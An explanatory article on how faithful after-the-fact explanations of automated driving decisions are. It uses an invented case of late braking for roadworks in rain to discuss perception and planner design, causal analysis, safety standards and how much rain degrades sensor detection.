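# How reliable are after-the-fact explanations of automated driving decisions? The case of rain and late roadworks detection

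## What counts as an accurate explanation of a driving decision?

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. When the vehicle does something unexpected, the passenger, the maker and sometimes an investigator want to know why. The answer is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a decision that the system, a separate program or a person produces after the decision. Researchers have built many tools that generate such accounts. To judge whether an account is accurate, we first need to decide what it should be accurate about.

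In an invented example, a car under automated control is travelling along a dual carriageway in steady rain. Roadworks ahead close its lane, with a row of cones tapering across it. The car holds its speed for longer than a careful driver would, brakes hard just short of the first cones, and then moves into the open lane. There is no collision, but the passenger complains and is told, "Rain delayed detection of the roadworks."

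If a car brakes late for roadworks in the rain, most people would accept rain as the explanation, because rain is bad for cameras. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), defines an explanation as any information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. The rain explanation meets that definition even if rain had nothing to do with the braking. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), cites a more demanding standard from Doshi-Velez and Kortz, under which an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The rain explanation seems to answer the second, since it implies that the car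 would have detected the roadworks sooner on a dry day. That is a claim about the car's internal workings, so checking it requires some knowledge of them.

### Perception, planner and the networks that merge them

Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of cones, a lane edge and a lorry ahead, and the lorry's speed. The planner uses that description to choose a path and a speed. It outputs the planned path, a sequence of future positions for the car to follow.

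In a modular system, engineers build these parts as separate pieces of software that pass readable results from one to the next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional design. An engineer with the logs of a modular car can look up when a cone first entered perception's list of objects and see what the planner did next. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) treats the ease of finding where an error began as the design's main advantage. The drawback is that errors pass from one part to the next and accumulate. Finding an error's origin may also be somewhat harder than the paper suggests. A log that shows a cone entering the list late locates the delay in perception, but it does not show what caused the delay, and perception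 is usually itself a neural network.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that turns raw sensor data into a path or direct steering and braking commands, without needing a list of objects. Whatever corresponds to "cone" inside the network is a pattern spread over many numbers, and nobody can look up when that pattern formed as they could in a log. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach, and quotes Waymo's view that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale Waymo operates.

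Waymo's cars fall somewhere between the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large learned model that still outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout in structured form. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a fast module breaks the scene into dozens of separate items while a vision-language model considers it as a whole. A car can therefore be partly readable, and how much an engineer can learn about a late reaction varies by maker.

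A more recent design, the driving vision-language-action model (VLA), is a single neural network system that takes camera images and produces both text and a planned path. Its core is a language model that also accepts images, and a component called the action head turns the core's internal state into motion. Hu and colleagues also describe a two-part variant, in which the language model only offers guidance and a separate planner works out the path. Either form can produce a sentence such as "slow down because cones block the lane", which looks like the explanation a passenger or an investigator wants.

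### Who gives the explanation

The explanation "rain delayed detection of the roadworks" could come from the driving model itself, a separate explainer program, or an engineer or company working from records. These sources would have very different access to the facts.

If the hypothetical car runs on a driving vision-language-action model (VLA), the network that computed the path can also generate the explanation. No other source is closer to the decision. However, the network generates text that fits its inputs and training, and nothing in that process requires it to use a record of its earlier computation.

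A separate explainer program is further removed from the driving decision. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues at Berkeley built an early and influential one, described in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), by training a text generator alongside a driving network. The training sentences came from people who watched dashcam videos of human drivers, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are often an observer's rationalizations and that no one can obtain a true record of what the driving network "was thinking". They therefore separate "introspective" explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from "rationalizations", which justify its behaviour afterwards. They tried to produce introspective explanations by tying the text generator to the image regions that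 the driving network weighted most heavily. A program without such a tie has only the video and the car's movements. Given wet tarmac and hard braking, it may well produce a sentence about rain, because a driving instructor watching the same clip would have written one.

After a trip, the engineer or company has time to study sensor recordings and logs and to run the software again. Atakishiyev and colleagues allow anything from minutes to years for such an explanation. Sometimes this is the only evidence available. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", an International Telecommunication Union scenario in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. But records hold only what the car stored, and the person reading them may have a stake in the result. Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may choose and optimise post-hoc explanations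 to persuade users, at the expense of showing how the system works. Their warning is about explanation software, but it also applies to a company's press office.

### Faithful and plausible

The terms for this problem come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who hear it. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper's example, which is close to the Berkeley case, is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. Such a generator will tend to produce plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

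Faithfulness is also different from truth about the world. In one version of the invented example, it is raining, but perception detects the cones at the usual distance. The planner holds its speed because a stored map still shows the lane as open, so the car brakes late. The reply to the passenger describes the weather correctly but is unfaithful, because the rain did not contribute to the late braking. An engineer who believed the reply would work on the cameras and leave the stale map uncorrected.

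In the second version the road is dry and the sun is low. Glare fills the front camera, and one piece of the software classifies the glare as rain. Its designers made perception demand more evidence in rain, so it waits for several extra frames before it adds the cones to its list. If the engineer now reports that the system registered rain and therefore waited, the report is faithful, though the system was wrong about the world and not a drop had fallen. (The shorter wording, "rain delayed detection", would be literally false here. It would still send the engineer to the right piece of software.)

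Jacovi and Goldberg insist that explanations should cover wrong decisions just as well as right ones, and the glare case shows why. If evaluators score an explanation by comparing it with the reason a competent human would have given, they reward the system for describing good driving even when it drove badly, such as when it reacted late to roadworks.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. If experienced drivers rated the rain sentence, their ratings would measure how convincing it is.

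*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) used explanations that people wrote for short clips of automated vehicles. Readers were more satisfied with explanations written in answer to a question about purpose than to one about what would have changed the behaviour. The paper concludes that people will probably prefer accounts of a vehicle's reasons, aims and information to accounts of how it works. "The car couldn't make out the cones in the rain" will therefore tend to satisfy people more than "the detection score stayed under its threshold for eleven frames", even though an engineer could check the second explanation and not the first.

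Weather seems to be a particularly easy reason to give. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving VLA of the same name, criticizes existing collections of driving explanations for citing superficial factors such as "sunny weather". One of its examples gives the wet road as part of the reason for keeping a steady speed. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes visible objects from causally relevant ones, since a parked car in plain view may have no bearing on what the vehicle does. Everyone in the car can see rain, so it is natural to mention, but mentioning it does not show whether it affected the decision.

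Jacovi and Goldberg consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees software predict that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the software's actual reasoning. The judge would be better off knowing that no reliable explanation existed. The passenger in the hypothetical car loses little by believing a wrong explanation, but the same explanation in an accident file could cause investigators to miss a defect.

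Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the research assumes a system should give similar explanations when it receives similar inputs and makes similar decisions, though they don't endorse this assumption. It offers a partial check. Suppose the invented car made the same approach twice, in the same rain, and braked in the same way. If the explanation was rain the first time and a lorry blocking the view the second, there would be good reason to doubt the explanations. If it was rain both times, that would prove much less, since a program that gave rain as the reason on every wet day would also pass.

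Perfect faithfulness is the wrong standard, because an explanation simplifies and will therefore depart somewhere from what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose working with degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks, or kinds of input to the same model. An explainer could be dependable for stops at red lights in clear weather and poor for lane closures in rain, so its accuracy in the first case would be little evidence of its accuracy in the second.

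### Text written before the decision

A driving VLA can also write its text before it plans a path. Such text is stated reasoning, which papers call chain of thought or, in NVIDIA's case, chain of causation. *Alpamayo-R1* takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes the reasoning text, and then produces a path covering roughly the next six seconds. This text is not post-hoc in the ordinary sense, but the order alone does not show that the text produced the path.

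The order alone does not show this. A falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The stated reasoning and the planned path likewise both depend on the camera images. Each element of the *Alpamayo-R1* sequence depends on all the earlier ones, so the component that computes the path receives the images and the motion history as well as the text. It may rely on the text heavily, slightly or not at all. If the cones are clear in the images, the network could brake for them regardless of the text.

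In other designs, the words have even less opportunity to affect the action. Hu and colleagues write the general form of a driving VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x stands for the inputs, F for the language-model core and H for the action head that turns the core's internal state into an action a. The formula has no term for the finished sentence, and designs differ in whether they feed it back in. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that the planning component of one driving VLA, OmniDrive, does not depend on the reasoning text at all. They describe stated reasoning as a double promise that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the thing it names is a relevant cause of the manoeuvre. Researchers can test the first part by editing the text and observing whether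 the path changes.

The training data is a further reason for caution. For *Alpamayo-R1*, human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed recorded clips, looking for causes in the two seconds before a decision and using the six seconds after it to determine what the decision was. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) also starts from the logged path and looks for the reason that best fits it. So a model that writes its reasons in advance has learned from reasons that others supplied afterwards. NVIDIA adds a later training stage that rewards agreement between text and path, which should make flat contradictions rarer. But agreement doesn't show that the path depends on the text, since both could follow from the same images.

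Sometimes there is no written reasoning to examine. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller onboard model that saves computation during routine driving by generating reasoning only when needed. If the invented car ran on such a model, and the seconds before the cones were treated as routine, the model would have planned the driving for those seconds without generating any reasoning text. The explanation "Rain delayed detection of the roadworks" would then have to come from a later query to the model, another program, or a person with the logs.

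## What would have to be true for rain to have caused the late braking?

"Rain delayed detection of the roadworks" is literally a claim only about detection. A passenger who has asked why the car braked so late will take it to mean that the car braked late because it detected the cones late. But rain can delay detection without affecting the braking. Tracing the effects of rain from the camera to the brakes shows how this can happen and where delays can arise.

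### From the camera to the brakes

Rain first has to change the sensor data. Drops on a lens smear the picture, and falling rain lowers the contrast between a cone and the road behind it, by an amount that depends on the sensor and the weather. But a change in the data may not change the result. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023), a study of how small errors in automated driving grow into dangerous behaviour, gives the example of an obstacle's colour, which always alters the camera image but may or may not be responsible for a particular failure to detect the obstacle.

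The detector then gives each possible object in each video frame a confidence score, and the software ignores anything that scores below a threshold. In rain, a distant cone may stay below the threshold for longer. The threshold is a design choice, since a lower one would detect cones sooner but cause more false alarms. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, divide the total lag into computing time and "algorithmic delay", the time an algorithm takes to determine that an object exists. They also found that this delay has little effect on average precision, the usual accuracy score. When they suppressed the first five detections of every object in their test videos, average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while their delay measure rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. A maker could therefore report nearly unchanged accuracy in rain for a car that detects cones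 much later.

A tracker links detections from frame to frame, and one detection is rarely enough to start a track. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes a common rule that starts a track only after an object has matched in several consecutive frames, to keep phantom objects off the list. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) uses the same kind of rule. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires at least five matches and a track age of at least 0.5 s, and it deletes an unconfirmed track that goes more than 0.2 s without an update. At 25 m/s, a car travels 12.5 m in that half second in any weather.

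Such a rule can greatly magnify the effect of rain. In an invented example, a camera delivers ten frames a second, the detector finds a given cone in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, and the tracker requires five detections in a row. The expected wait is then (1 − p⁵) / (p⁵(1 − p)) frames. If p is 0.9 on a dry day, the wait is 6.9 frames, or 0.7 s. If rain lowers p to 0.6, the wait is 29.7 frames, or 3.0 s. A car at 25 m/s travels 57 m in the extra 2.3 s. If the software had accepted a single detection, the expected wait would have been 1/p frames, and the same rain would have added only about a twentieth of a second.

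(Real detection is less regular. The probability rises as the car gets closer, and Mao and colleagues found many more objects with very long delays than a constant probability predicts.)

Cones also stand along verges and around holes in the next lane, and braking for all of them would be dangerous. After detecting cones, the system therefore still has to establish that the row crosses its own lane, which may require several cones and a clear view of how they line up. This kind of interpretation can be slow even in good conditions. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented an extreme case in its report on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. It was night, but the road was dry and lit by street lights. The vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 s before impact. The software then classified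 her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her tracking history to predict her path. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the vehicle's path only 1.2 s before impact, 4.4 s after the radar detected her.

The planner can delay braking for reasons other than late detection. A van close behind makes hard braking risky, and a car alongside may block the open lane. In Tempe, the planner at first produced a path around the pedestrian. Once that path was no longer possible, a feature called action suppression delayed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. The invented car would travel 25 m during the same delay.

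The last step is braking. According to the NTSB, Uber's system limited deceleration under automated braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under that second limit, a car would need 0.8 s to reach a deceleration of 4.0 m/s², which adds about as much stopping distance as 0.4 s of not braking at all. Rain can also lengthen the stop without affecting the camera, since tyres grip a wet road less well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima class road friction as a condition that doesn't affect the camera image but does affect whether a braking error leads to harm. A car could therefore stop too late because of rain even though it detected everything on time, and the explanation "rain delayed detection" would then be wrong about how rain caused the late stop.

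### The same log from two different cars

In the invented example, the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and takes 0.5 s to start braking after a decision. Perception detects the cones, meaning the tracker has confirmed them, at 150 m in dry weather and at 90 m in rain. At this speed, the 60 m difference delays detection by 2.4 s. The car covers 12.5 m before it starts braking, which leaves 137.5 m to stop in dry weather and 77.5 m in rain. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a constant deceleration of v²/2d, which is 625/275, or about 2.3 m/s², in dry weather and 625/155, or about 4.0 m/s², in rain.

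The harder braking is unpleasant for a passenger but leaves a margin. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that harder braking can make up for a brief lapse, but eventually not for one that persists. If the invented car could brake at 7 m/s², it could no longer make up for the lapse once it was within about 57 m of the cones.

Suppose the car has one of two planners. In Case A, the planner brakes as soon as perception detects cones. In Case B, it brakes only once the system classifies the lane as closed, which happens at 90 m in any weather, perhaps because the cones appear to run along the edge of the road when seen from further away.

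| | Cones detected at | Decision to brake at | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, dry | 150 m | 150 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| Case A, rain | 90 m | 90 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| Case B, dry | 150 m | 90 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| Case B, rain | 90 m | 90 m | 4.0 m/s² |

Rain delayed detection of the roadworks by 2.4 s in both cases, but the delay explains the hard braking only in Case A, where the car would have braked gently on a dry day. In Case B, the car would have braked just as hard on a dry day.

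The two wet drives also produce the same times for detection, the closure judgement and braking. An engineer who had only those times could not tell the cases apart, however carefully the car had recorded them. The cases differ in what the car would have done in the dry, which is why replaying the drive with the rain removed is an attractive test.

Many real cases probably fall in between. If the planner in Case B could recognise the closure at 95 m on a dry day, rain would still have delayed detection by 2.4 s, but would have delayed braking by only 0.2 s and raised the deceleration from 3.8 to 4.0 m/s². The explanation "rain delayed detection" would then be true but would account for very little of the braking the passenger felt.

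### But-for causes, and where the test fails

Comparing the wet drive with a dry one applies what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The test concerns particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes claims about such events from general ones like "smoking causes lung cancer". One of his examples is an accident caused by a car's faulty brakes rather than by the pouring rain. The general claim that rain is bad for cameras makes the passenger's explanation more likely, but it can't establish what happened on one drive.

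The test also requires the effect to be described precisely. Halpern and Pearl discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire during the May storms, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and not in June, so a naive but-for test makes the rain a cause of the forest burning. Bennett found that unacceptable, since the rain only delayed the fire. On Halpern and Pearl's account, the rain did not cause the fire, but it did cause the fire to happen in June rather than May. Likewise, the cones caused the car in Case A to brake, and the rain caused it to brake at 90 m rather than 150 m.

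A harder problem arises when either of two things would have been enough to cause the outcome. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) gives the example of a road accident in which Alice is texting at the wheel and Bob runs a red light. If Alice had put her phone away, Bob would still have caused the crash, so her texting doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test, although most people would hold her partly responsible. Similarly, if two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match would have burned it down, neither arsonist counts as a cause under the test.

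Case B fits this pattern if we treat the planner's rule as something that could have been different. Without the rain, the car still brakes at 90 m because of the rule. If the rule is removed instead, so that the planner brakes on detection, the car still brakes at 90 m in rain because of the rain. The braking moves back to 150 m only if both are removed. Neither the rain nor the rule therefore passes the but-for test, even though the late braking had a cause.

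Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by writing the situation as a set of equations, each describing one mechanism that an outside change could override. For the invented car, one equation is enough to show the method:

decision distance = min(D, C)

D is the distance at which perception detects the cones, 90 m in rain and 150 m when dry. C is the distance at which the row of cones would meet the planner's test for braking, 150 m in Case A and 90 m in Case B. The car decides to brake at the smaller of the two distances, because it must have detected the cones and the row must meet the test.

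Under their definition, a candidate is an actual cause of an effect if it meets three conditions. First, the candidate and the effect both happened. Second, changing the candidate would have changed the effect, possibly after setting some other variables to values they did not actually have. Third, the candidate contains nothing superfluous. For example, striking a match while sneezing is not a cause of a fire, because the sneeze is unnecessary. Without a restriction, the second condition would let in almost anything, so they also require that, with the candidate in place, the effect still occurs whether those other variables take their altered or their actual values.

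If C is set to 150 m in Case B, the car decides at 90 m in rain and at 150 m when dry, so the weather determines whether it brakes late. In rain, it brakes late whether C is 150 m or 90 m, so the restriction holds too. Rain is therefore a cause of the late braking, as is the planner's rule. This seems generous to the passenger's explanation, because without the change to C, the car would have behaved the same way in dry weather.

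Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter because it lets the analyst freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. With C frozen at 90 m, removing the rain changes nothing, so rain alone is not a cause. Rain and the planner's rule together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". The revision therefore distinguishes Case B from situations in which two things are both necessary, where each is a cause under every version of the definition. The tracker illustration is one of those situations. Rain lowered the detector's success rate, the five-in-a-row rule turned this into a delay of over two seconds, and removing either would have removed nearly all of the delay.

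Whether rain counts as a cause also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model. If the analyst treats the planner's rule as fixed and only the weather as a variable, rain in Case B is not even part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model represents the situation better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, even call judgments of actual causation subjective.

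The choice of model is less arbitrary than it may sound, because the question usually determines it. The passenger wants to know why this car, with the planner it had, braked so hard. That question takes the planner's rule as given, and on those terms the rain made no difference in Case B. An engineer deciding what to repair can change both the detector and the planner, so "part of a cause" is the more useful answer. A better detector alone would not change the braking in Case B in any weather, while correcting only the planner would help on dry days but leave the car braking late in rain.

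Whether rain counts as a cause can also depend on what is considered normal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of defaults to the definition because the equations alone sometimes give results that most people reject. In later versions of this idea, an imagined situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Showing that rain was a cause in Case B involved imagining a planner that recognises the closure from 150 m. That comparison is fair if competent planners normally manage this, but arguably should not count if none could. A view about how well a planner ought to perform can therefore affect the answer to what looked like a purely factual question about rain.

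The evidence must also distinguish between the possible causes. Halpern and Pearl observe that to show in court that one gunman's shot was fatal, and not another's, you need a fact that would have differed between the two possibilities, such as the side on which the bullet entered. The times in the wet log are identical in Cases A and B, so they can't show which case occurred. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) automates the search for Halpern-Pearl causes of safety failures in engineered systems, but its method requires an explicit model of the system's states and the transitions between them. An engineer could write such a model for a modular car with a readable closure rule. An end-to-end network may contain nothing that corresponds to C, in which case even the question of whether the planner's rule was to blame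 needs rewording.

### Rain as a triggering condition

Car safety engineers have their own terms for this division between the weather and the machine, which come from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). The standard covers dangerous behaviour in systems where nothing has broken. It applies when a working camera's pictures are too poor for the detector, while a camera's electrical failure falls under ISO 26262.

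ISO 21448 divides the cause of such behaviour into a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency. The triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. The functional insufficiency is the weakness in the system that this condition activates. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the inaccurate perception.

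*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists weather and glare among the external factors that can act as triggers. But a trigger alone is not enough to cause an error. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that poor weather can cause errors in a vehicle's picture of its surroundings if perception has a corresponding insufficiency. "Rain delayed detection" is therefore an incomplete account even in Case A, where it is correct, because it omits the insufficiency, which, unlike the rain, is under the maker's control.

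The omitted part depends on what the engineers had set out to build. ISO distinguishes a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's restricted range, from an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or error in the requirements. If the invented car's designers required detection at 150 m in rain and the detector managed 90 m, its performance was insufficient. If they never set a figure for rain, or chose one too short for fast roads, the specification was insufficient. The requirements could also have covered speed. At about 19 m/s instead of 25, the car could have detected the cones at 90 m and still stopped with gentle braking of 2.3 m/s². A requirement to slow down when poor visibility shortens the detection range would have made this rain nearly harmless, so the lack of one explains the hard braking as well as the rain does.

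In Case B, the insufficiency that matters on a dry day is in how the system judges the closure and plans for it, and the layout of the cones triggers it. The standard can cover this kind of insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard to a planner on its own. The detector is still weak in rain, and that weakness would begin to affect the braking as soon as someone corrected the planner.

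ISO also provides the term "potential triggering condition" for a condition whose ability to initiate the reaction nobody has yet established. The rain in the invented example fits this term as long as the engineer has only the log of the wet drive. Tests on other roads might show that rain can delay this detector by two seconds or more, but they would not rule out Case B. To drop the word "potential" for this incident, the engineer would need evidence that the same car, with the same planner and at the same speed, would have braked sooner in the dry.

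## How much does rain affect the detection of roadworks?

The log of one wet drive can't show whether the invented car would have braked sooner in the dry. General evidence on how much rain shortens sensors' detection range, and on how well driving systems detect roadworks in dry weather, can help estimate how likely that is. If a system often reacts late to roadworks in dry weather, rain is a weaker explanation for a late reaction on a wet day.

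### What rain does to each sensor

Rain can weaken a sensor's signal in the air, and it can also wet the sensor, the road and the object ahead. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakening in the air the primary effect and everything else secondary, including drops on the sensor and changes in how well a wet target reflects. Many models of sensors in rain include only the primary effect because it is easier to calculate.

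Raindrops on a camera lens can almost disable a detector. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) ran a pedestrian detector on images from a camera mounted outside a research car. The detector found the pedestrian in every frame when the lens was dry, but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. Blowing a jet of air across the lens raised this to 41.6%. These percentages are a poor guide to production cars, because the test used only 100 seconds of video per condition and an old, lightweight detector. Many cars also keep a camera behind the windscreen, where the wipers clear its view, although an engineer at the American motoring organisation AAA told Autonomous Vehicle International that passing wipers can briefly block it.

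Rain blurs camera images even when the lens is clear. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) drove a car towards fixed sensors in an indoor rain hall, starting 20 m away. In daylight, rain made the images less sharp but affected the detector's confidence much less than fog did. In the dark, with only the car's lights on, the detector often missed the car.

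Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. Raindrops absorb and scatter some pulses and send others straight back, which creates false returns close to the sensor. Puddles deflect pulses that would otherwise return from the road. In the rain hall, lidar returns from the ground fell from about 14,000 to about 8,000. Artificial rain can exaggerate the false returns. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of lidars in a weather chamber, found that heavy, uneven rain from the sprinklers looked like solid pillars to the lidars.

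Cones return few lidar points even in dry weather, so they have few to lose in rain. In *Lightweight LiDAR-Based Cone Detection Framework Using Random Forest for Formula Student Driverless* (2026), a lidar with 32 laser lines got fewer than five points from a cone more than 15 m away, in tests without rain. Motorway cones are larger than these student racing cones and would return more points. Still, Weihmayr and colleagues required an average of ten lidar points to count a pedestrian as detected, and the racing cones beyond 15 m would not have met that threshold.

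Rain affects radar less than the other sensors, but radar is not much help with cones. Sezgin and colleagues found that in rain it kept returning many points from the approaching car, although it also picked up the rain itself, as far as 11 m away in the heaviest rain. Cones are usually plastic, and radar often gets no reflection from non-metallic objects. *CRAFT* (2022), which combines camera and radar, matched radar points to 70% of the cones its camera software proposed, and only 57% of those matches were genuine.

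Spray is a separate problem because it depends on traffic as well as rain and can continue after the rain stops. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) used a dedicated spray dataset for testing because the widely used nuScenes driving dataset contains rain but no large clouds of trailing spray. In *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a lidar network trained on nuScenes misclassified spray as several other things. If the invented car were following a lorry, spray could hide the cones, but the lorry itself could also hide them in any weather.

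### How much detection range rain takes away

The most useful measurements for the invented example come from a 200 m test track in Virginia. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024) describes tests in artificial rain averaging 21 and 40 mm/h, with a vehicle and a dummy pedestrian or cyclist as targets. The lidars lost about 1% of their range for each mm/h of rain. At 40 mm/h, the radars lost about 20% of their range for the vehicle and more for the dummy. The long-range and short-range cameras lost at least 60%. Another camera, which detected only vehicles, lost 20%, possibly because its software was built for driver assistance.

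The table applies these losses to the invented car, which travels at 25 m/s, detects cones at 150 m in the dry and takes 0.5 s to start braking.

| Loss of range | Measured at 40 mm/h for | Cones detected at | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (dry) | 150 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 20% | Vehicle-only camera | 120 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 40% | Lidars | 90 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 60% | Long-range and short-range cameras | 60 m | 6.6 m/s² |

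The drop from 150 m to 90 m in the invented example is therefore realistic for a downpour, although the comparison is rough because none of the targets in Virginia was a cone. But 40 mm/h is far more than ordinary steady rain. Weihmayr and colleagues note that 16 mm/h already counts as heavy, and *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that rain above 50 mm/h is rare even in the tropics. Sezgin and colleagues, however, call 16 mm/h "light" because it was the lowest rate their rain hall could produce. Results for "light rain" from such a hall may therefore apply to rain that most drivers would call heavy.

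If the lidar trend continued below 21 mm/h, which the Virginia tests did not check, rain at 5 mm/h would shorten the invented car's detection range by 7.5 m, or 0.3 s of travel. That is too little to explain the hard braking. A 60 m loss in ordinary rain would need another cause as well, such as water on the lens or a tracker that turns a few missed frames into a long delay.

Tests in natural rain also suggest that the amount of rain matters a great deal. *RainSense* (Xia et al., 2025) contains 728 short recordings of a dummy at various distances, in weather ranging from clear to torrential rain. Heavy and torrential rain blurred the camera images and left fewer lidar returns, but barely affected radar. *Automated Vehicle Perception Sensor Evaluation in Real-World Weather Conditions* (Goberville, Ahmed et al., 2023) reports that mild rain on a single day weakened lidar returns by 22% but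 had no measured effect on the camera detector's confidence.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a detector can find fewer objects in bad weather while its confidence scores stay the same, so unchanged scores don't show that detection is unaffected. To limit missed objects, the paper set a separate threshold for each type of weather. This kept misses within a 20% limit but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image.

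Rain can make a car react too late, too early or not at all. AAA sprayed simulated rain at the windscreen cameras of cars with driver assistance, and according to Autonomous Vehicle International, the cars hit a stationary vehicle target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h. None warned that the water was affecting their performance. USDOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) summarises earlier US government tests in which some cars braked for falling rain as if it were an object, while others stopped detecting the vehicle ahead and sped up. Both errors were usually brief.

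Rain lowers detection scores much less in public driving datasets. *nuScenes* (2019) reports only a small average drop on its rainy scenes, and one camera-based detector scored slightly higher on them. However, the dataset labels a scene as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped. Late detection also barely affects average precision, the score used in these comparisons, as Mao and colleagues showed.

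A further limit is that the nuScenes benchmark scores cones only within 30 m, according to *CRAFT*. The invented car covers that distance in 1.2 s. Cones are hard to detect even at this short range. *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists a standard lidar detector that scores 86 out of 100 for cars and 58 for cones. These scores don't show whether a car can detect cones at 150 m, in rain or in dry weather.

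### How well systems detect roadworks without rain

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents the main public collection of roadworks images, compiled at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 7,416 images from 18 US cities, nearly all taken in daylight and good weather. Two general-purpose detectors, designed to find any object a user names, scored average precisions of 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on roadworks objects. A detector trained on the new images scored 29.9. It scored 43.8 on objects that appear large in the picture and 16 on those that appear small, as distant ones do.

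Signs ought to give the earliest warning, but software also struggles to read them from far away. A text reader got 56% of the words right on roadworks signs, but 13% on small ones. Enlarging the part of the image around each small sign raised the score on small signs to about 35%. Roadworks equipment also varies between cities. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector in one city and adapted it to the others, but it still scored 5.4 points lower on cones and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels than a detector trained on all the cities.

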